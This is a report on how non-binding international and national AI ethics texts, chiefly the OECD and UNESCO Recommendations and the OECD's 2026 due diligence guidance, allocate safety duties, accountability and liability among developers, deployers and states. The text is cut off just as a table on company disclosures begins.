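# Non-binding AI ethics principles: how international and national texts assign responsibility for safety

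## What non-binding AI texts are and what it means to assign responsibility

Non-binding AI texts are documents in which governments, international organisations or companies set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence, without creating a legal obligation. These texts, which lawyers call soft law, include recommendations from United Nations agencies, codes and declarations from summits, guidelines from national ministries, and pledges that AI companies sign. Many deal with safety, but they differ considerably on who should ensure it and what happens if nobody does.

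Much of what governments have written about the most capable AI is not binding. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from outside the United States and China for provisions on general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law.

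### Soft law and hard law

A statute comes from a legislature and applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. A treaty is an agreement between states under international law. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains that a state bound by a treaty must perform it in good faith, may not drop it because its preferences have changed, and owes reparation if its breach injures another state. If a state departs from a non-binding text, other states can still complain and apply political pressure, but they have no legal claim.

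The forms of soft law differ mainly in who writes them and for whom. An international organisation addresses a recommendation to states, and a state that formally joins the recommendation is called an adherent. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out that the AI recommendations of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, are addressed to governments rather than technology companies, although UNESCO's also offers companies ethical guidance. A code of conduct lists good practices for a type of organisation. A declaration records what the states at a meeting could agree on, usually in broad terms. Guidelines explain how a ministry or regulator would like things done, and a company pledge is a firm's promise about its own behaviour.

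A text is legally binding only if the parties meant to bind themselves, and its title is only a rough guide to whether they did. Lawyers look for signs of this intent, such as the language of obligation, ratification and registration with the UN. States that do not want to be legally bound often say so. For example, the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West accord on security, specified that the UN could not register it as a treaty. The distinction is still unclear enough that the International Law Commission (2025), the UN's body of legal experts, has a project on non-binding agreements, and the project's first substantive issue is how to tell them from treaties. Its drafting committee had provisionally adopted five draft conclusions by June 2026, according to Fife (2026).

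A treaty, for its part, binds nobody until it enters into force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Schwab and colleagues call the only binding international treaty on the subject, opened for signature in September 2024. It was still non-binding in March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?*

### Why governments choose soft law

The plainest reason governments issue non-binding texts is speed, because a ministry can publish guidelines without waiting for a vote. By July 2026, Brazil's AI bill had been before the legislature for more than three years. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that Canada's AI bill died when Parliament was prorogued.

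Soft law also suits governments that disagree. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) reviews the research on why states choose binding or non-binding agreements. Binding commitments lead states to bargain hard and at length. Non-binding ones are easier to negotiate and intrude less on sovereignty, and states sometimes agree to more than they would if they had to worry about enforcement.

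Uncertainty about the technology is another reason to use non-binding texts, because binding rules are harder to change when circumstances change. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and was already amending it in 2026. Some governments are also reluctant to regulate at all. In January 2025, the new Trump administration revoked the previous president's executive order on AI and issued one about sustaining American dominance in the field. A government with that outlook can still ask companies for pledges. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states unhappy with a binding rule sometimes promote soft law to undermine it.

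Governments give up credibility when they choose a non-binding text. A state that breaks a binding commitment suffers more, through legal sanctions or damage to its reputation, and a court or similar body can settle what the commitment means. Defenders of soft law reply that compliance is a poor measure of success. On this point, Shaffer and Pollack borrow the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, which means only that behaviour matches a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule changed the behaviour. If a code contains only what every company already does, every company will comply without changing anything it does.

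Soft law can also become hard law over time, a process known as hardening. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, and a later covenant made much of it binding. Something similar has begun with AI on a small scale. The Council of Europe's convention defines an AI system in the OECD's terms.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Judges treat a text as either binding or not, but the people who negotiate it see many degrees in between. In 2000, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal proposed three dimensions for describing these degrees, which Shaffer and Pollack adopt. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority the parties give to a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule.

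The invented clauses below show a weak and a strong version of each. They are about a developer, meaning an organisation that builds or trains an AI model or system.

| Dimension | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | "Developers are encouraged to test a model before release." | "Developers shall test a model before release." |
| Precision | "Developers shall test a model adequately before release." | "At least 30 days before release, developers shall test whether a model can break into a bank's network without human help." |
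| Delegation | "Developers shall decide whether a model has passed its tests." | "The national inspectorate shall decide whether a model has passed its tests, and may forbid its release." |

A text can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. The Helsinki Final Act was moderately precise but not binding, while the articles of the International Monetary Fund bind its members but in places require them only to "endeavor" to follow certain policies. Precision does not always make a rule stricter. Abbott and colleagues point out that if drivers normally do 50 miles an hour, a sign telling them to drive slowly may slow them down more than a speed limit of 55.

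Vagueness weakens a rule most where delegation is weak. National law is full of vague standards such as "due care", and they work because courts apply them. Such courts are rarer between states, so the actors a vague rule should govern mostly interpret it themselves. An AI company that promises "appropriate" testing, with no outsider to check, can likewise decide for itself what counts as appropriate. Leaving out a deadline has a similar effect. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, of which only six set a defined period. They argue that without a defined period, there is no point at which anyone has breached the duty.

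The three dimensions leave out the relationship between the issuer and the reader, which matters in practice. Schwab and colleagues looked at five documents on AI in financial services, none of which creates a statutory duty. But they classed 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable, because most of the documents came from authorities that already supervise the firms concerned. A bank that ignores a "should" from its supervisor can expect the supervisor to raise it at their next meeting, whereas a ministry writing to the general public has no such leverage over its readers.

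Abbott and Snidal call a text soft if it is weak on any of the three dimensions, so a vague treaty would qualify. In this report, soft law means only texts that state expected conduct but create no legal obligation by themselves.

### Safety duty, accountability and liability

"Responsibility" can mean several things, and an invented case helps to separate them. A hospital buys a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A software firm made the program by adapting a large model that another company had trained. One night the program puts a man with chest pain at the bottom of the list, and he dies in the waiting room.

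A *safety duty* is what someone should do to prevent harm from an AI system. Here that could mean testing the model on medical questions, warning the hospital about its known weaknesses, or having a nurse check the ranking. *Accountability* means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it, as the hospital's director might have to do before a public inquiry. *Liability* is a legal obligation to pay compensation or a penalty after harm, such as the compensation the man's family might sue for.

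These kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. The software firm may have skipped a test, the director may face the inquiry, and the court may order someone else to pay. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, for instance, AI systems count as products and their providers as manufacturers. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes this change as widening the set of operators open to liability claims.

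Soft law can set out a safety duty and provide for accountability, for example through published reports. It cannot create liability by itself, because liability requires a legal obligation.

Accountability also depends on who receives the explanation. Schwab and colleagues discuss a Brazilian resolution for the courts and a Japanese procurement guideline, under which public bodies report AI incidents to another part of the same state. The reports create a record, but nobody outside the government can judge it.

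### The problem of many hands

In the hospital case, three organisations had a part in the death, and none of them intended it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of situation the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses it alongside the "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for machines whose behaviour their makers can neither foresee nor control. The problem of many hands can arise even with entirely predictable machines, but with AI the two problems tend to occur together.

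Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, go along the supply chain and ask what each party knows. The developer knows the model's limitations and known failures but not how others will use it. The deployer adapts the model to the setting where harm actually occurs, often with less money and technical skill than the developer has. The user knows that setting best and may never have heard of the failures the developer found. At the far end is the recipient, in this case the patient, who had no part in any of it. (Reed and colleagues keep "deployer" for the firm in the middle. Below, the word covers any organisation that puts an AI system to use or offers it to others, so the hospital is a deployer too.)

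Better communication would only partly help. Reed and colleagues note that suppliers may withhold what they know for commercial reasons, that they may not realise they have created a risk, and that some risks arise only when components from different suppliers interact. Engineers' habits make the problem worse. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews in which Widder and Nafus found that engineers tend to take responsibility for the component they work on and may disregard harm elsewhere in the chain.

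As a result, the people who can prevent a harm may not be the ones who encounter it. A model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. If the model in the hospital's program tends to misread chest pain, the model's developer is best placed to correct that for all its customers at once, but the nurse is the one who sees the patient. This separation is greater with general-purpose models. The maker of a single-purpose medical program knows what it is for, whereas *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that many eventual uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee.

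### Allocation by role and by ability to act

Drafters can allocate duties by role or by ability to act. Under the first approach, each kind of organisation has a fixed list of duties, as the EU's AI Act sets out for providers (its word for developers), deployers, importers and distributors. Under the second, whoever is in a position to prevent a harm should prevent it, whatever their title. Reed and colleagues lean towards the second approach. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but give suppliers a share of responsibility based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

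Assigning responsibility by role is predictable because a company can look up its role and see what it has to do, and an outsider can check whether it did. The weakness is that some organisations fit none of the roles. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of firms whose tools are used by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. These tools can be central to what an agent does and to the risks it creates, but under the AI Act their makers are often neither model providers nor system providers.

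Allocation by ability has no such gaps, at least on paper, and it places the duty on those who can act on it. But someone has to judge in each case who was able to do what, much as with "due care". A court can make that judgement. Under a text with no court or regulator behind it, each company assesses its own ability, and a company that would rather not act has an incentive to conclude that the ability lay with others. Developers also have a reason not to look for dangerous flaws, since they can then say they did not know of any. Allocation by ability therefore seems to need more delegation, which soft law tends to lack, than allocation by role does.

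### Five questions for every text

Scholars who study rules have a method for taking them apart, called institutional grammar. *Computational Identification of Regulatory Statements in EU Legislation* (2025) demonstrates it on a rule that citizens must sort their recycling before throwing out their trash, or pay a fine. The rule has an actor (citizens), a word of obligation ("must"), an action (sorting), a condition (before throwing out the trash) and a consequence (the fine). Much the same parts, in a slightly different order, give five questions to put to any text on AI safety:

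1. **Who has to act?** It may be states, developers, deployers, or everyone involved. A duty on "all stakeholders" is hard to hold anyone to.
2. **What do they have to do?** Testing a model for a particular danger is a task that an outsider can check. "Promoting trustworthy AI" is not.
3. **At which stage?** Duties can apply during design and training, before release, in use, or after an incident. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) has a default for rules with no stated condition, which is to read them as applying under all conditions. In an AI text that can leave it open whether the developer or the deployer should move first.
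4. **How strong is the wording?** "Shall" and "must" are the language of law. "Should" expresses an expectation, and "are encouraged to" barely that. "Commit to" is different in kind, because with it the signatories make a promise about their own conduct. It sounds firmer than "should", but it covers only those who signed.
5. **What follows a breach?** The answer may be a fine, a critical report, some embarrassment or nothing. Of the 27 incident-reporting provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined, 19 state no consequence at all.

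The answers are often scattered. EU legislation commonly spreads the parts of a single rule over several sentences. With soft law, the consequence, if there is one, may lie outside the document, as it does with the bank and its supervisor.

The following sections cover only civilian texts. Military AI usually comes under separate rules, and the EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Many documents on military AI are also unpublished. Schwab and colleagues left the field out for that reason, because they could not have known whether a rule they failed to find was secret or did not exist.

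## The OECD Recommendation: every AI actor, according to role

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In May 2018 an OECD committee decided to form an expert group. Its more than 50 members came from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019.

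The OECD could have issued its principles as a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. It chose a Recommendation, a political commitment that adherents should do their best to carry out. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article on the 2024 revision, justifies the non-binding form on the grounds that governments can fit the principles to national conditions at a manageable pace. The OECD now counts 47 adherents, made up of its 38 member countries and nine others, including the European Union.

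A month after its adoption, the text had an effect beyond the OECD. At the Osaka summit in June 2019, the leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the Recommendation. Welcoming a text is less than adhering to it, and a G20 country that has not adhered falls outside the OECD's expectation of best efforts. The leaders also welcomed the wording of 2019, which the OECD has since changed. (G20 ministers took up AI again in a statement of September 2026.)

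The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the text covers generative AI, which produces writing, images and other content. In May 2024 it revised the principles and added passages on misinformation, misuse, shutting systems down and responsible business conduct.

### Who should act

The Recommendation has two main sections. The first contains five principles: inclusive growth and well-being (1.1), the rule of law and human rights (1.2), transparency and explainability (1.3), robustness, security and safety (1.4), and accountability (1.5). The second contains five recommendations to governments, on research, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, jobs and skills, and international cooperation.

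Adherents should promote and implement the five principles, and a separate clause calls on all "AI actors" to do the same "according to their respective roles". An AI actor is anyone who plays an active role in the lifecycle of an AI system, which includes planning and design, data collection, building or adapting a model, testing, deployment, operation and retirement. The term therefore covers both developers and deployers, whether they are individuals or organisations. "Stakeholders" are a wider group that includes AI actors and people who are only affected by a system.

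The five recommendations to governments contain little about safety. None calls for a regulator or for mandatory tests before a model's release. The closest provisions are a suggestion that governments "should consider" controlled environments for trying out AI systems, and a request to review their regulatory frameworks "as appropriate", to encourage innovation and competition. The safety duty thus rests mainly on AI actors, although governments adopted the text.

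### Principles 1.4 and 1.5

Under principle 1.4, AI systems should function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks at any point in their lifecycle. This applies in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, so a developer cannot excuse a failure by blaming a customer whose misuse it should have foreseen. The OECD does not say how much risk is unreasonable.

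The 2024 revision added a paragraph on systems that risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour. Mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that such systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". Undesired behaviour is enough, even if nobody is at risk. The OECD's background note adds that this should happen "by human interaction", but the paragraph itself does not mention humans, so an automatic cut-out might also satisfy it. The paragraph covers only the ability to stop a system and does not oblige anyone to use that ability.

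Often no single actor can override, repair and decommission an AI system. A customer can stop using a faulty program, but only someone with access to the underlying model can repair it. Only the developer can withdraw the model from every customer at once, and even the developer cannot if the public can download it.

Principle 1.4 does not name anyone who should provide these mechanisms. Principle 1.5, on accountability, addresses each of its provisions to AI actors:

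| Provision | What should happen | Who should act | Main qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4(a) | Systems are robust, secure and safe | Nobody named | No "unreasonable" risks |
| 1.4(b) | Mechanisms exist to override, repair or decommission | Nobody named | "As appropriate", "as needed" |
| 1.5(a) | Accountability for proper functioning and for respecting the principles | AI actors | Role, context, state of the art |
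| 1.5(b) | Traceability of datasets, processes and decisions | AI actors | Context, state of the art |
| 1.5(c) | Systematic risk management in each phase of the lifecycle | AI actors | Role, context, ability to act |

The last row combines allocation by role and by ability to act. An actor's role shows which part of the lifecycle it handles, the context shows how much is at stake, and the actor's ability to act limits what others can expect of it. The OECD does not rank the three, so it is unclear who is responsible when they point to different parties, for example when the deployer has the role but the developer has the ability to act.

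The phrase "ability to act" qualifies only the duty to manage risk. A small clinic with no engineers may therefore have a lighter duty to manage a system's risks, but paragraph (a) has no such allowance. Read literally, it makes the clinic accountable for the proper functioning of a system that the clinic can do little to improve, though the word "context" leaves some room to consider the clinic's limited ability to act.

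In 2024, the OECD moved traceability and risk management from principle 1.4, on safety, to principle 1.5, on accountability, which it considered the most appropriate principle for them. As a result, principle 1.4 still describes what a safe system is like but no longer calls on anyone to make it safe. Paragraph 1.5(a) still links AI actors to safety, because it makes them accountable for respecting the other principles.

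The revision also expanded the paragraph on risk management. It added labour rights and intellectual property to the risks that AI actors should address. Actors should also cooperate "as appropriate" with their suppliers and users. These changes make risk management a job for a company's managers and buyers as well as its engineers. Traceability fits well under principle 1.5, because its stated purpose is to allow analysis of a system's outputs and "responses to inquiry". But the principle does not specify who may inquire or judge the answers.

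Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, applied the move to their comparison of national AI rules, which sorts regulatory requirements by OECD principle. They reassigned risk assessment, monitoring and similar requirements from safety to accountability, which raised accountability's share to 32 percent of the total even though no government had changed its rules. The effect was so large because a disproportionate share of governments' requirements concern risk.

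### A hospital, a software firm and a model developer

Suppose a hospital uses a program that looks for lung cancer in X-rays. A software firm made the program by adapting a general-purpose model from a large developer. The program works well on images from modern machines but misses tumours in images from the hospital's old machine, and a patient's cancer goes untreated for a year.

The Recommendation gives all three organisations duties because each takes part in the lifecycle. The developer built the model, the firm adapted it and the hospital operates it. Neither the developer nor the hospital can exempt itself by arguing that it only supplied a component or only bought a product. The traceability paragraph most naturally means that each organisation keeps records of its own part: the developer of its training data, the firm of its changes and tests, and the hospital of how its doctors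 used the results. Because risk management should be ongoing, a single check before the purchase would not be enough. The patient is a stakeholder without duties, and under principle 1.3 should receive the information needed to challenge the program's output.

The Recommendation does not specify who should have tried the program on the old machine. The hospital knew which machine it had, the firm knew which images it had tested, and the developer may have known that its model does poorly on grainy pictures. The task could belong to the firm that sold the program or the hospital that used it if judged by role, or to any of the three if judged by ability, since each had part of the information. They should cooperate "as appropriate", but the text does not specify which of them should raise the issue first.

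The Recommendation also does not make clear who should withdraw the program once a doctor notices the missed tumours, and it does not entitle the patient to compensation.

### The 2026 guidance for companies

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026, answers some of these questions. Due diligence here means a continuing process in which a company looks for harm it may be involved in, tries to prevent it and reports on these efforts. The guidance is voluntary and supports two OECD texts, the Recommendation on AI and the much older Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which cover business conduct in general.

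The guidance divides companies into three overlapping groups. The first supplies inputs such as data, computing power and capital, the second designs, develops, deploys or operates AI systems, and the third uses AI in its own business. The first group includes investors and chip makers, which may play no active part in a system's lifecycle. In the X-ray case, the developer and the software firm would both belong to the second group, and the hospital would belong to the third. *A new OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a civil-society commentary from OECD Watch, gives hospitals as an example of users.

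A company's expected response depends on how it is involved in the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop and provide a remedy. If it contributes substantially to harm that others also bring about, it should end its contribution, help to remedy the damage and press its business partners to act. If it is only "directly linked" to the harm through a business partner, it should use its influence over that partner. A company can move from one category to another. The OECD gives the example of a firm that buys training data from a supplier whose workers suffer from labelling graphic images. At first the firm is only linked to the harm, but if it keeps buying and does nothing, it may become a contributor.

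In the hospital example, the guidance divides responsibility more clearly than principle 1.5 does. If the software firm sold the program for all X-ray machines without testing it on old ones, it probably caused the harm or contributed to it. The developer would be directly linked to the harm through the firm, and should press the firm to fix the program. If the developer knew of the weakness and kept quiet, it would be closer to contributing. The hospital would have a hard time denying that it contributed if it kept using the program after its doctors noticed the problem. The guidance also states that "one enterprise's responsibility should not be shifted to others".

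It also goes further than principle 1.4 on stopping a system. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the OECD considers it important that the company stop development and deployment until it can manage the risks. There should also be "a high bar" for returning a model to service if it has been shown to be capable of causing harm.

The guidance has its own limits. Companies judge their own involvement, at least at first, and the OECD describes due diligence as a standard of improvement rather than perfection. The guidance is for multinational enterprises, so it usually does not cover a city hospital. OECD Watch, which had campaigned for a stronger text, found that the guidance gives too few examples of the harm AI can do and neglects governments as users of AI. OECD Watch still recommends that civil-society groups cite the guidance in complaints.

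### Reports and the policy database

The Recommendation sets no penalty for adherents or companies that ignore it, but it instructs the OECD's Digital Policy Committee to report to the Council on how adherents are implementing it. The committee's 2024 report concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it remained relevant, and the report led to that year's revision. The next report is due by May 2029, and later ones are due at least every ten years. This schedule is slow for AI, given that the OECD needed a new definition of an AI system after four and a half years.

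Since February 2020 the OECD has also run an online observatory with a database of AI policies, which now covers more than seventy governments. Countries and others can enter and update their own initiatives. The database makes it easy to see what a government has announced, but it gives little information about whether a developer has tested anything. The OECD also publishes an index of countries' progress in implementing the Recommendation and runs a reporting framework for companies under a separate G7 code.

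### Complaints to National Contact Points

A person harmed by an AI system cannot complain under the Recommendation itself, but can try complaining under the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Companies follow the Guidelines voluntarily, but governments that adhere to them must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints about companies. The OECD's annual report, *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), reports that 52 countries have one. Since 2024, principle 1.5 has called for AI actors to adopt "responsible business conduct", which is the subject of the Guidelines. A complaint would still have to allege a breach of the Guidelines, such as poor due diligence, rather than of principle 1.4.

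Individuals and organisations from any country can complain about a company that operates in or from the office's country. The office first decides whether the case deserves further examination. If so, it offers to mediate and closes the case with a public statement, which may include recommendations or a finding that the company did not observe the Guidelines. The office is not a court and cannot impose a fine.

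A Dutch case against Uber comes close to being an AI complaint. In April 2021 an international alliance of app-based drivers complained about pay, safety and the way Uber blocked drivers' accounts. Mediation never began because the two sides could not agree on its terms. The Dutch National Contact Point took until May 2025, four years after the complaint, to find that Uber had failed to observe the Guidelines in three respects. One was how it deactivated accounts, which fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and ways for drivers to appeal, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decision-making and allegations of racial bias. The office made recommendations and planned to follow up a year later. The case shows that a National Contact Point can examine automated decisions and publicly criticise a large technology company for them.

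The offices received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58. Individuals submitted 71 percent of them, but complaints from individuals were the least likely to be accepted. Among cases closed in 2025, the offices had accepted 12 of 14 from non-governmental organisations and 11 of 28 from individuals. The OECD expects that the offices' role in AI cases may grow with the new guidance.

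The Australian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2026) on a dispute unrelated to AI illustrates the difficulty. A man in the Philippines complained about Australian companies after losing his job with an outsourcing business. The examiner applied six criteria:

- the complainant's identity and interest in the matter
- whether the issue is material and substantiated
- whether the Guidelines cover the company
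- whether the company's activities seem linked to the issue
- how far other laws or proceedings limit what the office can contribute
- whether examining the issue would serve the purposes of the Guidelines

The complaint met the first four criteria at least in part and failed the last two. The man had taken the same events to many other authorities, which the examiner considered better placed to deal with them, and much of the complaint was essentially an individual employment dispute. It was refused after eight months, without a decision on whether the companies had done anything wrong.

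The cancer patient could face the same obstacles, especially with a lawsuit already under way. A patients' organisation's complaint about how the software firm tests its products would probably have a better chance than one patient's complaint about a missed tumour.

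## The UNESCO Recommendation: states must keep a human answerable

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives governments a much larger role in AI safety than the OECD's text does. UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, adopted it on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation addresses governments both as rule-makers and as AI actors, since they buy and run AI systems themselves.

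The Recommendation's 141 paragraphs cover subjects ranging from AI's carbon footprint to toy robots. Paragraph 27 contains a short principle on safety, under which unwanted harms should be avoided, prevented and eliminated throughout a system's life cycle. Like the OECD's safety principle, it does not specify who should do this. The Recommendation assigns duties in its passages on responsibility, impact assessment and redress.

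### What a UNESCO recommendation requires of members

The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) requires a two-thirds majority in the General Conference to adopt a convention but only a simple majority to adopt a recommendation. No state has to sign or join a recommendation, which is addressed to all members, including those that voted against it. Within a year of the end of the session that adopted it, each member must submit the text to its "competent authorities", the national bodies with power to act on it. Members also report on what they have done, and the General Conference considers the reports.

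The constitution is a treaty, so these procedural steps are legally binding, while the content of the Recommendation is not. Its preamble recommends that states apply it "on a voluntary basis". A government could put the text before its parliament, report that parliament took no action, and still meet its legal obligations.

When member states adopted the text, UNESCO's then head, Audrey Azoulay, said that the organisation would ask them to report regularly on their progress, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. Each government writes the report on its own progress. Under UNESCO's constitution, a member state loses its vote if it falls too far behind on its financial contributions, but not if it ignores a recommendation.

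### Responsibility must lead to a person or an organisation

The central rule, in paragraph 35, is that states should ensure it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of an AI system's life cycle, to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". A legal entity is an organisation that can own property and be sued, such as a company or a public body. The victim of a faulty system therefore does not need to find the engineer who made the mistake, as long as some organisation has to answer for it.

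The rule addresses the problem of many hands and prevents people from shifting responsibility to the machine. Paragraph 68 adds that states should not give AI systems legal personality, the status that allows a company to hold rights and debts in its own name. In 2017 the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider this status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. One argument for it is that victims could be paid from a fund or insurance policy attached to the robot, even if no human was clearly at fault. The main objection is that a machine has only the money its owner gives it, so a company could have its riskiest product made a legal person and leave victims to sue a machine that can't pay them.

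Paragraph 42 of the UNESCO Recommendation makes responsibility and liability attributable to AI actors according to their role in the life cycle, without choosing between them. This is close to the OECD's formula, but UNESCO explicitly counts end-users among the AI actors. A nurse who relies on a program to rank emergency patients could therefore be liable alongside the company that built it. A state could satisfy paragraph 35 by holding the nurse responsible for everything. Responsibility would then be easy to trace, but this would do little for safety because the nurse cannot repair the model. Paragraph 68 discourages this result by calling for rules that cover AI actors at every stage, and for new or clearer liability rules "where necessary".

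Under paragraph 26 of the Recommendation, "final human determination should apply" when a decision may involve life and death or is hard to reverse. Paragraph 36 is slightly looser. It allows people to hand over control in limited contexts because a system works better, and it rules out ceding life-and-death decisions only "as a rule". This leaves room for exceptions such as a car's emergency brake, which has to act before the driver can. In medicine, however, paragraph 123 reserves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment for humans in all cases.

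The Recommendation does not specify how much time or information the human needs. A doctor who has twenty seconds for each X-ray and approves whatever the program suggests still makes the final decision, at least formally.

### Assessment, oversight and redress

The main practical duties on safety cover the whole life of a system, and most of them fall on states:

| What should happen | Who should act | Stage | Paragraphs |
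|---|---|---|---|
| Set a procedure for ethical impact assessments | Governments | Before and during use | 50, 53 |
| Test systems that may endanger human rights | AI actors | Before release | 51 |
| Monitor systems, their data and the people involved | States and companies | All stages | 52 |
| Develop measurable international safety standards | States, international organisations and other bodies | Not specified | 64 |
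| Investigate and redress harm | States, with companies offering remedies of their own | After harm | 55 |

An ethical impact assessment examines how an AI system could affect people's rights, workers, the environment and society. Governments should specify how to carry one out, particularly for public authorities. The assessment should allow for external review and be open to the public "where appropriate". Paragraph 57 first addresses whether a public body should use AI for the task at all. If the system would violate human rights, the state should prohibit its use.

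The Recommendation recommends that states let oversight authorities monitor the AI systems that governments acquire for sensitive uses such as policing, welfare and health care. These authorities can include data protection authorities, which in many countries are independent of the ministry that bought the system. On redress, paragraph 55 calls for "strong enforcement mechanisms", and paragraph 54 covers cross-border harm. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the Recommendation has no delegation of its own but recommends that states create some domestically.

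Paragraph 64 could have made the safety duties much more precise. International standards with testable levels of safety would let an outsider determine whether a system complies, but the Recommendation sets no such levels itself and gives no deadline for developing them.

### What falls on companies directly

Most of the Recommendation applies to companies through their governments. Under paragraph 48, the main action is for states to adopt effective measures and ensure that companies and others adhere to them, partly by "encouraging" these groups to develop tools for impact assessment and due diligence.

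A few provisions name companies alongside states. Both should set up due diligence and oversight to identify, prevent and account for the effects of AI on human rights, and should monitor systems after release. Companies should also let people contest decisions that affect their rights, and paragraph 38 calls for a designated staff member who can review and correct those decisions.

Paragraph 51 contains the clearest safety duty before release. If a system has been identified as a potential risk to human rights, AI actors should test it broadly before putting it on the market, in real-world conditions if necessary. The paragraph does not specify who should identify the risk, which again gives developers a reason not to look for it. The Recommendation was also adopted a year before ChatGPT's release, and its testing duty mentions none of the dangers that later texts on frontier models single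 out, such as help with biological weapons.

Under paragraph 120, a developer in a country with ethical standards for AI should respect them when it sells to a country without any. This would stop a company from reserving a safer version for customers at home, although the provision is no stronger than the exporting country's standards.

### The two assessment tools

Member states asked UNESCO for help in putting the Recommendation into practice, and UNESCO launched two tools in Prague on 13 December 2022. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a country, and the Ethical Impact Assessment examines a particular AI system. A 2021 UNESCO press release, republished by India Education Diary as *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, describes the Ethical Impact Assessment as a tool for the countries and companies that develop or deploy AI.

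If a hospital were buying a program that reads X-rays, the readiness assessment would cover whether the country has suitable laws, skills and infrastructure. The impact assessment would cover the program itself, including whom it could harm and how the hospital would monitor it. The impact assessment is closer to a safety duty because it can reveal a problem that someone can fix before the program reaches patients.

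A readiness assessment covers five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. It combines indicators, such as research spending, with a national consultation, and leads to policy recommendations. UNESCO (2025) counted over 70 countries implementing the methodology, but this figure refers to work under way, not finished reports. According to Indice Latam, Chile was the first country to complete the process, in under a year. Outside donors, including Japan, the European Commission and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, have paid for much of the programme.

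The results UNESCO reports mostly concern capacity. In Kenya, 17 percent of people in rural areas had internet access, compared with 44 percent in towns. In South Africa, 15 percent of the population had basic computer skills. Chile's assessment came closer to the question of responsibility. It found that ministries coordinated poorly on data and that the state knew too little about how technology affected vulnerable groups. UNESCO selected these findings for a UN commission on science and technology, so they may underrepresent what the assessments found about law. Cambodia had no finalised AI strategy, according to the summary of its report in OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026).

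India published its assessment on 16 February 2026, during the AI summit in New Delhi. UNESCO (2026) produced it with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, and a law firm, Ikigai Law. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* reports that the team consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, and examined governance, workforce readiness and infrastructure. Because the government helped assess itself, officials have a reason to take the results seriously, but the assessment is less independent. The report only makes recommendations, so its effect depends on whether Indian ministries adopt them.

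Some evidence suggests that the Recommendation has influenced national policy elsewhere. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, reports that the AI strategies Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana published in 2025 drew on it. UNESCO is crediting its own text here, and national strategies are usually non-binding themselves.

### What companies disclose

The same publication, which appeared in March 2026, is mainly a study of 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. It is based on a survey that UNESCO and the foundation built around the Recommendation. A large language model filled in the survey from each company's public documents, such as annual reports and privacy policies, and only where the evidence was explicit. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their results.

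The researchers sampled more heavily from large companies and from sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers, so the sample is not representative of business in general. Smaller firms would probably do worse, since the largest companies in the sample reported dedicated staff or bodies for AI governance more often than the smallest did.

Companies disclosed plans and committees far more often than working controls:

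| What companies disclosed | Share of all companies |
|---|---|
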